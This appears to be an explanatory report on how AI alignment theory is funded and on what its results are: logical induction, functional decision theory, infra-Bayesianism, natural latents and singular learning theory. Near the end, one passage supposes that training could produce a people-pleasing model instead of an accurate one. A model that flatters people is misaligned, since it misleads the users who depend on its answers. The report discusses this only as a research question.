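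Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public, relies partly on regranting, in which several people who know the field each get a budget and can fund projects without convincing a committee. In 2023 it planned to distribute about $2 million in six months this way. Timaeus's first $142,000 came through Manifund, eighteen months before Open Philanthropy's much larger grants. Small funds can therefore matter more than their budgets suggest, because they help groups build the track record that larger funders want.

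Donors disagree about how useful such intermediaries are. In its simulation with an extra $5 million, SFF allocated $580,000 to Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund. Mowshowitz thinks SFF should not fund organisations that pass the money on, but considers them a reasonable choice for small donors who do not want to do much research. The distinction makes sense because SFF already pays people to find good projects, and a second intermediary would repeat their work.

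### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The project's backers included the Canadian and British governments, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and brought the total to £27 million.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application's relevance, feasibility and originality, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results. They chose 101 for the next stage and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals and selected 60.

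Fewer than one in thirteen applicants received funding, though 59% of those shortlisted did. The average award was about £450,000, more than SFF gave most theorists in 2025. Recipients can also receive computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the £27 million pays for theory, because the institute classifies projects by field and has not given a split between theory and experiment. OpenAI lists computational complexity, game theory, information theory and cryptography among the subjects covered, which suggests that theory has a substantial share. The institute's three examples show how hard it is to draw a line:

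- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying which rules and incentives would make AI systems behave well. Their project is mainly theoretical.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are using ideas from physics to make the results of training more predictable, and will test their method on real models.
- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

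The institute chose these examples to show the range of projects, so a reader cannot conclude from them that a third of the money supports pure theory.

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it planned to invite new applications in the summer of 2026. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, however, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers whose projects end soon therefore cannot rely on a second round.

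### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme originally aimed to build a mathematical "gatekeeper" for AI. A powerful system could act in the world, for example by balancing an electricity grid, only after a proof had shown that the risk of harm was acceptably low.

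ARIA planned to fund mathematical tools, machine learning to make AI systems use them, and trials in industry. It set aside £18 million for the machine learning and intended to give all of it to one non-profit. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

The competition ended without a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the abilities he had meant to pay for. Shortly before the deadline, he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. One of them suggested stopping the competition immediately, and they did.

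Nora Ammann, who had founded the fellowship programme PIBBSS, later succeeded Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools and gives up the hope that governments would soon agree to require gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled the second phase of the industrial trials but let existing projects finish.

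The programme now aims to help AI systems write software with proofs that it works correctly, and its first application is computer security. By late 2026 ARIA was accepting proposals for security software at any time. Teams worked in eight-week cycles while others tried to break what they had built. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Some of the £59 million still pays for abstract mathematics, including ways to describe systems that mix software, physical machinery and neural networks. But a proof that a firewall works does not show that the AI system that wrote it has the right goals. Counting the whole sum as funding for alignment theory would be misleading.

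Dalrymple's decision was probably sensible, since he no longer believed in the work he was about to fund. It also shows that public money can be less secure than it looks. ARIA kept its promises to teams that already had contracts, but it cancelled the competition for the £18 million grant while the five teams were preparing for it.

### Dependence on a few funders

Coefficient Giving's two 2026 grants far exceed what the other funders provide. It has promised $118 million to Resolution and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, excluding conditional money. The Alignment Project provides at most about $36 million, if all of it counts as theory, and the SFF awards listed above add $2 million. On this rough count, which leaves out ARIA and the smaller funds, Coefficient Giving supplies about three-quarters of the total.

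Dependence on one main funder matters most if that funder has a mistaken view of alignment, because it could shape most of the field around that view. When many donors judge independently, a good idea that one rejects may appeal to another, and a bad one is less likely to attract a lot of money. Researchers might also avoid criticising the main funder or its favourite ideas, even if nobody asked them to.

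A large funder can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund stopped paying grants in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency company behind it collapsed. Coefficient Giving is much more stable, but it could change its priorities.

To deal with this, Open Philanthropy limited itself to about half of MIRI's budget in 2017, and SFF uses matching pledges. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown that AI systems can speed up theoretical work. The plan is reasonable, but it leaves the largest organisation in the field dependent on one donor's opinion of it in its early years.

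Small donors have an advantage when they know a researcher's work personally. Mowshowitz advises them to support such people, especially when a large funder would find the work hard to understand. He also argues that constant fundraising damages research, because people choose projects they can easily explain to donors. He recommends unconditional grants to individuals who have already done good work. Such grants would free theorists to follow difficult ideas for years, but they would also make it easier to keep funding someone who has stopped producing useful work.

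### Personal ties

Several people in this field have worked for both funders and research groups. Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions in 2016 and later founded ARC. Ammann ran a small research charity before directing ARIA's programme. Former Alignment Project staff helped to found Resolution, which now has money to give to others.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff had close ties to the people and organisations it supported. It considered these ties useful as well as risky, because they gave staff information that outsiders lacked. This is a serious argument because few people can follow the research, and barring staff from funding anyone they know would exclude many of those best able to judge it.

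Its policy therefore relied on disclosure. At least once a year, staff who investigated grants had to list relevant relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, along with any financial interests. The legal team decided which conflicts were important. Depending on how serious a conflict was, the investigator might have to tell the people who approved the grant, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw. Because these disclosures were internal, outsiders had to trust that staff followed the rules.

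The Long-Term Future Fund handled conflicts of interest less formally in its early years. Members voted in a shared spreadsheet, where anyone with a possible conflict noted it and the others decided what to do. The fund later drafted a stricter policy, *Request for Feedback*, and asked the public to comment on it. The draft was meant to cover more kinds of relationship than the general rules of the charity that then hosted the fund.

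SFF publishes enough for outsiders to partly check how it handles conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but could not join the discussion or give it money. In 2025, the general track's recommenders included MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares. That track contributed only $46,000 of the $1.607 million MIRI received, and the Freedom Track supplied the rest.

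Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track, declares a conflict of interest over Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong. The Freedom Track contributed $26,000 of Lightcone's $1.311 million. Both figures are what one would expect if the people concerned had stayed out of the decisions.

They do not settle the matter, because SFF gives totals for each track and not for each person. Three of the twelve recommenders also remained anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their ties. A recommender who withdraws from a decision still knows the colleagues who make it. Recommenders can, however, publicly dissociate themselves from a grant, and in 2025 some did so for two recipients, neither of them a theoretical research group.

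The Alignment Project also has a possible conflict of interest, because Bengio sits on its advisory board and his organisation, LawZero, won one of its grants. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals, and there is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision to fund LawZero.

AI companies have a different conflict of interest because they pay for research that might show their products to be unsafe. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, is also on the project's advisory board. Anticipating this concern, OpenAI said its money would fund more projects in the existing competition and would not influence the selection. That assurance is more credible because the UK institute controls the process.

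### New money from AI companies

The next large source of money may be the AI industry's wealth. Resolution expects an "enormous influx" from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds a large stake in OpenAI, and from Anthropic's shareholders after the company goes public. Mowshowitz expects staff at both companies to give more as they become able to sell their shares. Some of this money is already in donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities much later.

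In the summer of 2026, commentators discussed as much as $50 billion a year in new giving to charities of every kind, but nobody knows how much of it will reach alignment theorists. Others pointed out that people who become rich young often wait decades before giving much away. Share prices could also fall before potential donors sell.

The money would reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving, particularly if hundreds of employees each decided where to give. But many of these donors know one another, read the same websites and may ask the same few people for advice. Mowshowitz encourages them to discuss their choices with people they trust, but warns against letting large foundations decide for them.

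It would also tie the research more closely to the companies whose AI it is meant to make safe. Resolution's founders stayed outside those companies partly so that they could raise the alarm. They would be less free to do so if their salaries depended on a foundation whose wealth rose and fell with OpenAI's value. An employee who has sold all their shares has less reason than such a foundation to mind what the researchers find.

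## What has the research on decision theory and agency produced?

MIRI's best-known results concern how to form reasonable beliefs about mathematical statements before they are proved, and how to choose well when someone else can predict the choice. Theorists at MIRI and at smaller, later groups have also studied cooperation between programs, learning in a world too complicated to model, the nature of concepts, and goals expressed mathematically. Most of the results are theorems about idealised agents. A few have appeared in journals or at academic conferences, and the rest circulate as preprints and forum posts.

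### Logical induction

People can be uncertain because they lack information or because they have not worked out what follows from what they already know. Someone who has not seen a coin land cannot work out by reasoning which side came up, but they could calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

Ordinary probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Under its rules, a statement is never more probable than anything that follows from it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from "1+1=2", as every mathematical truth does. A person who is certain that 1+1=2 would therefore have to be certain of the digit too.

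In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a weaker requirement based on markets. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Prices can change every day, while a slow process publishes proved theorems one at a time. Traders buy and sell at the listed prices. Each trader is a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

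The logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues requires market prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues measure these on a given day by valuing the trader's holdings under every combination of truth values that the theorems published by then allow.

A market that priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever would fail. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the proof appeared, each new share would bring a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader could never lose more than it spent before the proof.

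The digits of π illustrate what the criterion requires when a proof will not arrive in time. Suppose that every day the market must price the statement that some very distant digit is a 7, and that no efficient method can predict such digits. If the price is always 15 cents, a trader who sells receives 15 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents per sale.

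The trader must also limit its losses, which it can do by waiting for the result of each bet before making the next and selling one share for every $10 it owns. It then gains 1.5% of its wealth when the digit is not a 7 and loses 8.5% when it is. After 1,000 bets, 100 of them on digits that turn out to be 7s, it has about 90 times its original money. At a price of 6 cents, the trader could profit by buying instead. The daily price must therefore approach 10 cents. Once a computer has calculated a particular digit, the price of the statement about it goes to $1 or $0.

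Prices can also reflect patterns that nobody has proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Each individual case can still be proved by running the program for long enough. A trader could profit by buying shares in these cases whenever they were cheap, so their prices must approach $1. For later cases, the price gets close to $1 long before anyone could finish running the program.

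Statements can refer to their own prices without causing a paradox. One example is a statement that is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 80 cents. Buyers would make money at any lower price, and sellers at any higher one. The definition allows traders to change their orders only gradually as prices change, so there is always some price at which they neither buy nor sell. Over a long series of such statements, that price approaches 80 cents.

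Garrabrant and colleagues prove that suitable prices exist and give an algorithm for finding them. Each day the algorithm combines more of the efficient traders than the day before into one large trader. It gives each one a budget and gives less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm is far too slow to run. To enforce the budgets, it must check the combinations of true and false that are still possible, and 100 unsettled statements can have about 10^30 such combinations. The paper describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

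Even a faster version would guarantee little about how good the prices are on any particular day. The trader that bets on π might wait millions of years between bets, and its profits would still count under the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate how long the price of every provable statement will take to settle near $1. Such a program could decide whether any given statement was provable, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

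The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a theory of this kind. The algorithm has 12 of them, and no computable method could have them all. Another of the 17 is the ability to answer sensibly when asked what would follow from an impossibility, such as Fermat's last theorem being false. It is unclear whether the algorithm has this ability, and MIRI's decision theory depends on questions of this type.

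### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops its theory through several puzzles. The most famous is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. They can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a 99% success rate has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected them to take both.

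Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the action that would be the best news about their situation. It treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor did:

- Taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.
- Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

In causal decision theory, only the effects of an action matter. The predictor has left, so nothing the person does can change what is in the boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is $1,000 better for any q, but people who reason this way usually leave with only $1,000.

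Functional decision theory also recommends taking only the opaque box, but for a different reason. It treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function, the procedure that turns a person's beliefs and goals into an action. The predictor made her forecast by building an accurate model of that procedure. Like two calculators working on the same sum, the person and the model give the same answer unless one malfunctions.

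The person therefore asks what would happen if the procedure's output were "take one box". The model would almost certainly have given the same output, so the opaque box would have a 99% chance of being full. The expected sum is again $990,000, but only because the prediction depends on the procedure.

The theory and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes some people enjoy smoking and gives 99% of them cancer, while people without it have a 1% risk. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000.

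A simple evidential theorist refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision procedure and smoking doesn't change the risk of cancer. Some versions of evidential theory also permit smoking, and the theory's defenders reply that only a very unusual real case would be a problem for it.

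Yudkowsky and Soares support their distinction by imagining two offers to a causal decision theorist. The first, made before the predictor's forecast, would bind her to take only one box. She would gladly accept, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. The second would bind her never to smoke, and she would refuse it because it would not protect her from cancer. The two cases therefore differ by her own standards. Someone who follows functional decision theory gets the benefit of the first offer even if nobody makes it.

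Causal theorists often answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, just as a predictor could reward anyone who always picked the option that came first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a predictor would reward people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. Anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box, whatever their reasons.

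*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) applies functional decision theory to a puzzle in which a man knows that Death will come tomorrow to whichever city Death has predicted he will be in. When he leans towards staying in Damascus, causal reasoning favours fleeing to Aleppo, and when he leans towards Aleppo, it favours staying. A functional decision theorist expects Death's prediction to match whichever city he chooses, so he stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the journey.

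### Philosophers' objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers a blackmail victim who can prevent the exposure of a ruinous secret by paying $1 and knows that they will never face a similar choice again. A functional decision theorist would refuse to pay, because a blackmailer who can predict refusals rarely targets people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" and thinks the victim should obviously pay.

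The value of this policy depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose exposure costs $100,000 and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, but mistakenly approaches one refuser in a million. Refusers then lose 10 cents on average, and payers lose $1. If the error rate were one refuser in a hundred, refusers would lose $1,000 on average, and a functional decision theorist would pay too. The objection therefore applies only when the blackmailer is extremely reliable, as Schwarz stipulates.

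*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme example. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected the person to choose the right box, and she left a note saying so. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She died long ago, and nobody else is left in the universe.

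Functional decision theory recommends the left box even though the person can see the bomb in it. The reasoning is that if the person's decision procedure had output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb. MacAskill argues that people who know exactly what each option will bring should always take the better one, and that no theory that breaks this rule can be right.

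Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied that the problem specifies the predictor's error rate, so it is fair to judge a policy by the chances before anyone sees the note. Someone whose policy is to choose left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning, and otherwise saves $100. By that standard, the policy is better unless avoiding the fire is worth more than $10^26.

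Another commenter noticed that the example does not specify what the person in the predictor's simulation saw. If they saw an empty left box, they would have taken it, so a real person who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor made a mistake and can pay the $100 without abandoning the theory.

The verdict on these examples depends on what it means for a theory to do well. Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow functional decision theory may be richer on average, because predictors treat them better. He prefers to compare how people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, and by that test followers of causal decision theory usually do better. One reader objected that with perfect predictors some of these situations could never arise, and Schwarz answered that his predictors were fallible.

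He also describes a case where he thinks functional decision theorists do not do better in any sense. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory advised against children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory tells him to have children. A causal theorist in his position would stay childless and be happier.

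MacAskill thinks the theories answer different questions. Causal and evidential theorists ask which act is right, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which way of deciding would serve a person best over a lifetime. A causal theorist can say that betraying a partner is the right act in a particular case and still recommend becoming someone who cooperates, since others will treat such a person better. Schwarz suggests that evolution or an engineer could get similar results by changing what agents want. For example, a proud person who would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail doesn't need a new decision theory to resist it.

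More examples cannot settle this disagreement, because each side judges them by its own standard. Demski states his clearly. He prefers a related theory, updateless decision theory, under which a person chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities they had before observing anything.

MacAskill replied that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, and then learned that they prefer hummus, should surely not order avocado because of their earlier beliefs. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what people learn, so "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "order avocado", even by the earlier beliefs.

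A more technical objection is that the theory requires people to suppose something mathematically impossible. A procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so a person whose procedure outputs "take both boxes" has to consider what would happen if it output "take one box", which is a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic, anything follows from such a falsehood, including that the opaque box holds a million and that it holds nothing. Schwarz adds that beliefs revised this way would probably break the laws of probability, and he asks why people could not instead suppose that they are the kind of person who takes one box.

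Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have not explained how to reason from such falsehoods, but claim that causal theorists need to do it too, because someone who imagines acting differently while their procedure stays the same is also imagining an impossibility. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) answers that causal theorists hold fixed only which things depend causally on their act, not the initial conditions. So they never have to imagine taking one act when the initial conditions guaranteed another.

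It is also unclear when a prediction depends on a person's procedure. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This predictor has no model of anyone's reasoning, so functional decision theorists would presumably take both boxes. Yet the evidential case for taking one box hardly changes, since with these sums a predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. Demski suggested accepting that the theory recommends taking both boxes here. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the reason for the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

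There may be no fact about which procedure a physical object follows. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omits it wherever an ordinary one shows it. The two calculators do the same sums in different notation if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different sums if it means "negative".

Demski replied that Yudkowsky and Soares left the theory vague on purpose, so that it would cover several related theories, and that other theories face similar problems. Evidential decision theory, for instance, has trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove in advance what it will do. He also pointed out that updateless decision theory avoids the impossible suppositions in simple problems with one decision-maker. These replies make the general approach more plausible, but they do not supply the missing definition.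 Until someone supplies it, nobody can program functional decision theory in full, which is a serious weakness in a theory intended partly for machines.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

The idea that two agents can follow the same reasoning becomes precise if both are programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program playing this game could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then betray a program whose code differed by a single comma.

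In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others, working with MIRI, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise betrays. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which states that if a system of mathematics can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C.

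Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. This reasoning is a proof that if C is provable, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely betray them. The group therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but betrays programs that always cooperate.

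The original FairBot can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch later proved a version of the result for programs with a limited search. Both versions require each program to know the other's code.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A standard statistical learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well. Many of its guarantees require one hypothesis on the list to be true. This is unrealistic for a machine in the real world, because the world includes the machine itself and is far too complicated for the machine to store a complete description of it.

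Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing their alternative, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. In their theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The learner finds each policy's lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, then chooses the policy for which that value is highest.

For example, a hypothesis might state that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the others open. A learner can use this hypothesis without understanding the whole sequence. If someone offers it $3 for certain or $10 if a particular open digit is a 1, it takes the $3, because in the worst case that digit is not a 1. An ordinary learner that gave the digit a 50% chance of being a 1 would value the gamble at $5 and accept it.

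Economists had used this kind of worst-case rule since the 1980s. Kosoy and Appel extended it to agents that learn while they act. They also applied it to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, by treating any wrong prediction as leading to an infinitely good outcome. An agent that plans for the worst case then ignores the possibility of a wrong prediction and takes only one box.

The theory's caution is also its main drawback. If a hypothesis leaves too many possibilities open, the worst case is terrible whatever the learner does, so the rule gives little guidance.

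### Time and concepts

Garrabrant later developed finite factored sets, a framework for studying what can be inferred from data about the order of events. A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds together with a list of questions, or factors, such that each combination of answers describes exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

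Suppose an observer has two yes-or-no records, X and Y. X is "yes" 60% of the time, and Y differs from X 20% of the time, whether X is "yes" or "no". The four possible worlds then have two natural factors, the value of X and whether the records differ. X depends only on the first factor, while Y depends on both, so X comes before Y.

The reverse order does not fit the data, because the records differ 14% of the time when Y is "yes" and 27% of the time when it is "no". The usual method, which draws arrows between X and Y, could not show which came first, but Garrabrant's method can because it also includes a new variable for whether they differ. It assumes that the exact 20% pattern is not a coincidence.

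Garrabrant proved that two variables share no factor if and only if they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This result links his definition of time to statistical independence, which an observer can estimate from data.

John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds will form the same concepts. Their answer is the natural latent, a hidden quantity that meets two conditions. Once someone knows the quantity, separate parts of the data give no further information about one another, and each part alone is enough to work out the quantity. The bias of a coin roughly meets both conditions if the parts are two long series of tosses.

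Their central theorem has a short proof in the exact case. Suppose Alice can work out her hidden quantity from either of two parts of the data, and Bob's hidden quantity makes those parts independent once its value is known. When Bob's quantity is fixed, Alice's can still be worked out from either part alone. Since the parts are then independent, hers cannot vary. Bob's quantity therefore determines Alice's, even if they describe the world very differently. If both quantities are natural latents, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions, because real data rarely meets the conditions exactly.

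Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation treats concepts as a way to store information so that it is easy to find. Each stored item has a label showing which questions it helps to answer. The aim is for the items relevant to any given group of questions to contain as little unnecessary information as possible.

Suppose answering question 1 requires the independent bits a and b, and answering question 2 requires a and c. The best system stores a with a label for both questions, and stores b and c separately. Answering either question then means reading two bits, and answering both means reading three. Storing the full answers separately would take four bits for both questions, because a would appear twice. Storing everything in one item would mean reading all three bits to answer either question.

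Eisenstat proved that when two people store the same information without waste, the items they store correspond. The result is similar to Wentworth and Lorell's, but it also covers concepts relevant to only some of the data.

### A goal in mathematical form

Orthogonal, Tamsin Leake's organisation, proposed giving a superhuman AI a goal called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. A person saves a question in a file on a computer, thinks for a fixed period, and saves an answer in a second file. For any other question q, Leake's definition specifies the answer the person would have given if the first file had contained q.

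The mathematics has to describe possible universes as computations, find the two files within them, replace the first and read the second. The person's answer could include another question for a further imagined version of themselves, so the process could continue far longer than one interval. Eventually one of these versions would describe what the AI should aim for, and the AI would pursue that.

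No computer could carry out this calculation, so the AI would have to estimate its result. To do that, it would need to handle uncertainty about mathematics, which is the problem logical induction addresses, and to reason about what would have happened if a file's contents had been different. A small mistake in the definition could pick out the wrong data as the "answer", and a powerful AI would then pursue a meaningless goal. Leake and her colleagues published much of the formal definition in 2023, but no one has proved that an AI with this goal would be safe.

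### Publication and later use

Functional decision theory had the most difficulty in peer review. Schwarz recommended that the journal accept Yudkowsky and Soares's paper after major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz denies that they rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares work outside academia, and points out that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Soares and Levinstein, an academic philosopher, later published a paper on the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the subject.

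| Result | What its authors established | Where it appeared | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Existence of the prices, and many of their properties | Preprint in 2016, refereed conference paper in 2017 | Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer adapted it to decisions in 2023 |
| Functional decision theory | A proposal with worked examples, but no account of its impossible suppositions | Preprint in 2017, philosophy journal in 2020 | Philosophers still dispute it |
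| Cooperation by Löb's theorem | Proofs for several programs | Workshop paper in 2014, Critch's version in a logic journal in 2019 | Other researchers study related programs |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Many theorems, including limits on a learner's losses | Forum posts from 2020, refereed conference paper in 2025 | Kosoy's group continues it |
| Finite factored sets | The theorem linking shared factors to independence | Preprint in 2021 | University researchers helped to extend it in 2024 |
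| Natural latents | Exact and approximate theorems | Forum posts, preprint in 2025 | Other alignment theorists have checked and extended parts of it |
| Condensation | The correspondence between efficient ways of storing information | Online paper in 2025 | Eisenstat has joined Resolution's agent foundations team |
| QACI | A partial definition, with no safety theorem | Forum posts in 2023 | Last clear activity in 2023 |

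The refereed paper on logical induction, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), repeats the criterion and the proof that suitable prices exist. Other theorists sometimes check unrefereed work. In 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in a result about natural latents that Wentworth and Lorell had announced. Lorell then proved a similar result using a different measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

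The results that passed peer review mostly addressed problems that academics already studied, such as rational choice, provability and learning under uncertainty, so referees could judge them without accepting MIRI's views about AI. Work on condensation and QACI has fewer obvious reviewers, and condensation is also very new.

The research has attracted limited interest from outside. Vincent Conitzer, a computer science professor, helped adapt logical induction, and the philosopher Preston Greene described functional decision theory as an improvement on a similar earlier theory. But much of the later work comes from people who had worked at MIRI or belonged to the same community.

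## What has the theory aimed at neural networks produced?

Timaeus, ARC and Simplex study neural networks, so they can test some of their mathematics on working programs. Timaeus measures how complicated a network's solution to a task is. ARC tries to calculate a network's average behaviour without running it on examples. Simplex works out what a network must represent to predict well. Experiments have confirmed some of each group's predictions, mostly in small networks or on artificial data.

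### Singular learning theory

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Often many settings work equally well. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives the same results with a = 1 and b = 6 as with a = 2 and b = 3, so its best settings form a curve rather than a single point.

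Standard statistics usually assumes one best setting and measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters, d. Watanabe's singular learning theory, on which Timaeus relies, instead uses the learning coefficient λ. The volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. With a single best point, λ is normally d/2. In the tiny network, d/2 is 1 but λ is ½, because moving along the curve does not increase the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that realistic models are singular, so ordinary parameter counting does not apply to them.

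The theory describes Bayesian learners, which give each setting a probability according to how well it explains the data. A solution, meaning a region of similar settings, has a score known as its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the average loss per point and log is the natural logarithm. A solution with a lower score is more probable. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.008 and λ = 30.

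| Data points | F for A | F for B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 356 | A |
| 117,000 | 1,287 | 1,286 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,138 | 8,414 | B |

A is more probable than B until the learner has about 117,000 data points, even though B fits better. The learner then switches to B. The switch is abrupt because a solution's probability falls exponentially as F rises. At 10,000 points, A is about 10^71 times more probable than B.

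*Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, learning favours the one with the lower λ. This could matter for alignment because, if an accurate model and a people-pleasing one score equally well in training, λ might determine which one a developer gets.

But developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian methods. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

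### What Timaeus and its collaborators measured

In 2023 Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and colleagues tested the idea on a very small toy network that compresses several inputs into two dimensions. They calculated that certain arrangements of the parameters, shaped like regular polygons, would be natural stopping points. When they trained the network by gradient descent, it paused at these arrangements as predicted, and it moved from simple ones with a high loss to more complicated ones with a lower loss.

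Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate it around the setting training has reached. They let the parameters move randomly nearby and record how much the loss rises on average. If many nearby settings work almost as well, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that this local version is more practical than the original, since researchers rarely know the best setting overall.

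Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues then tracked the estimate over the training of a language model with about three million parameters, and used the resulting curve to divide training into stages. The model first learned which pieces of text tend to follow one another in pairs, then longer phrases, and later developed the parts that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The group identified these stages after training and then looked for matching changes in behaviour. The match suggests that λ responds to real changes inside a model, but it does not show that anyone can forecast them.

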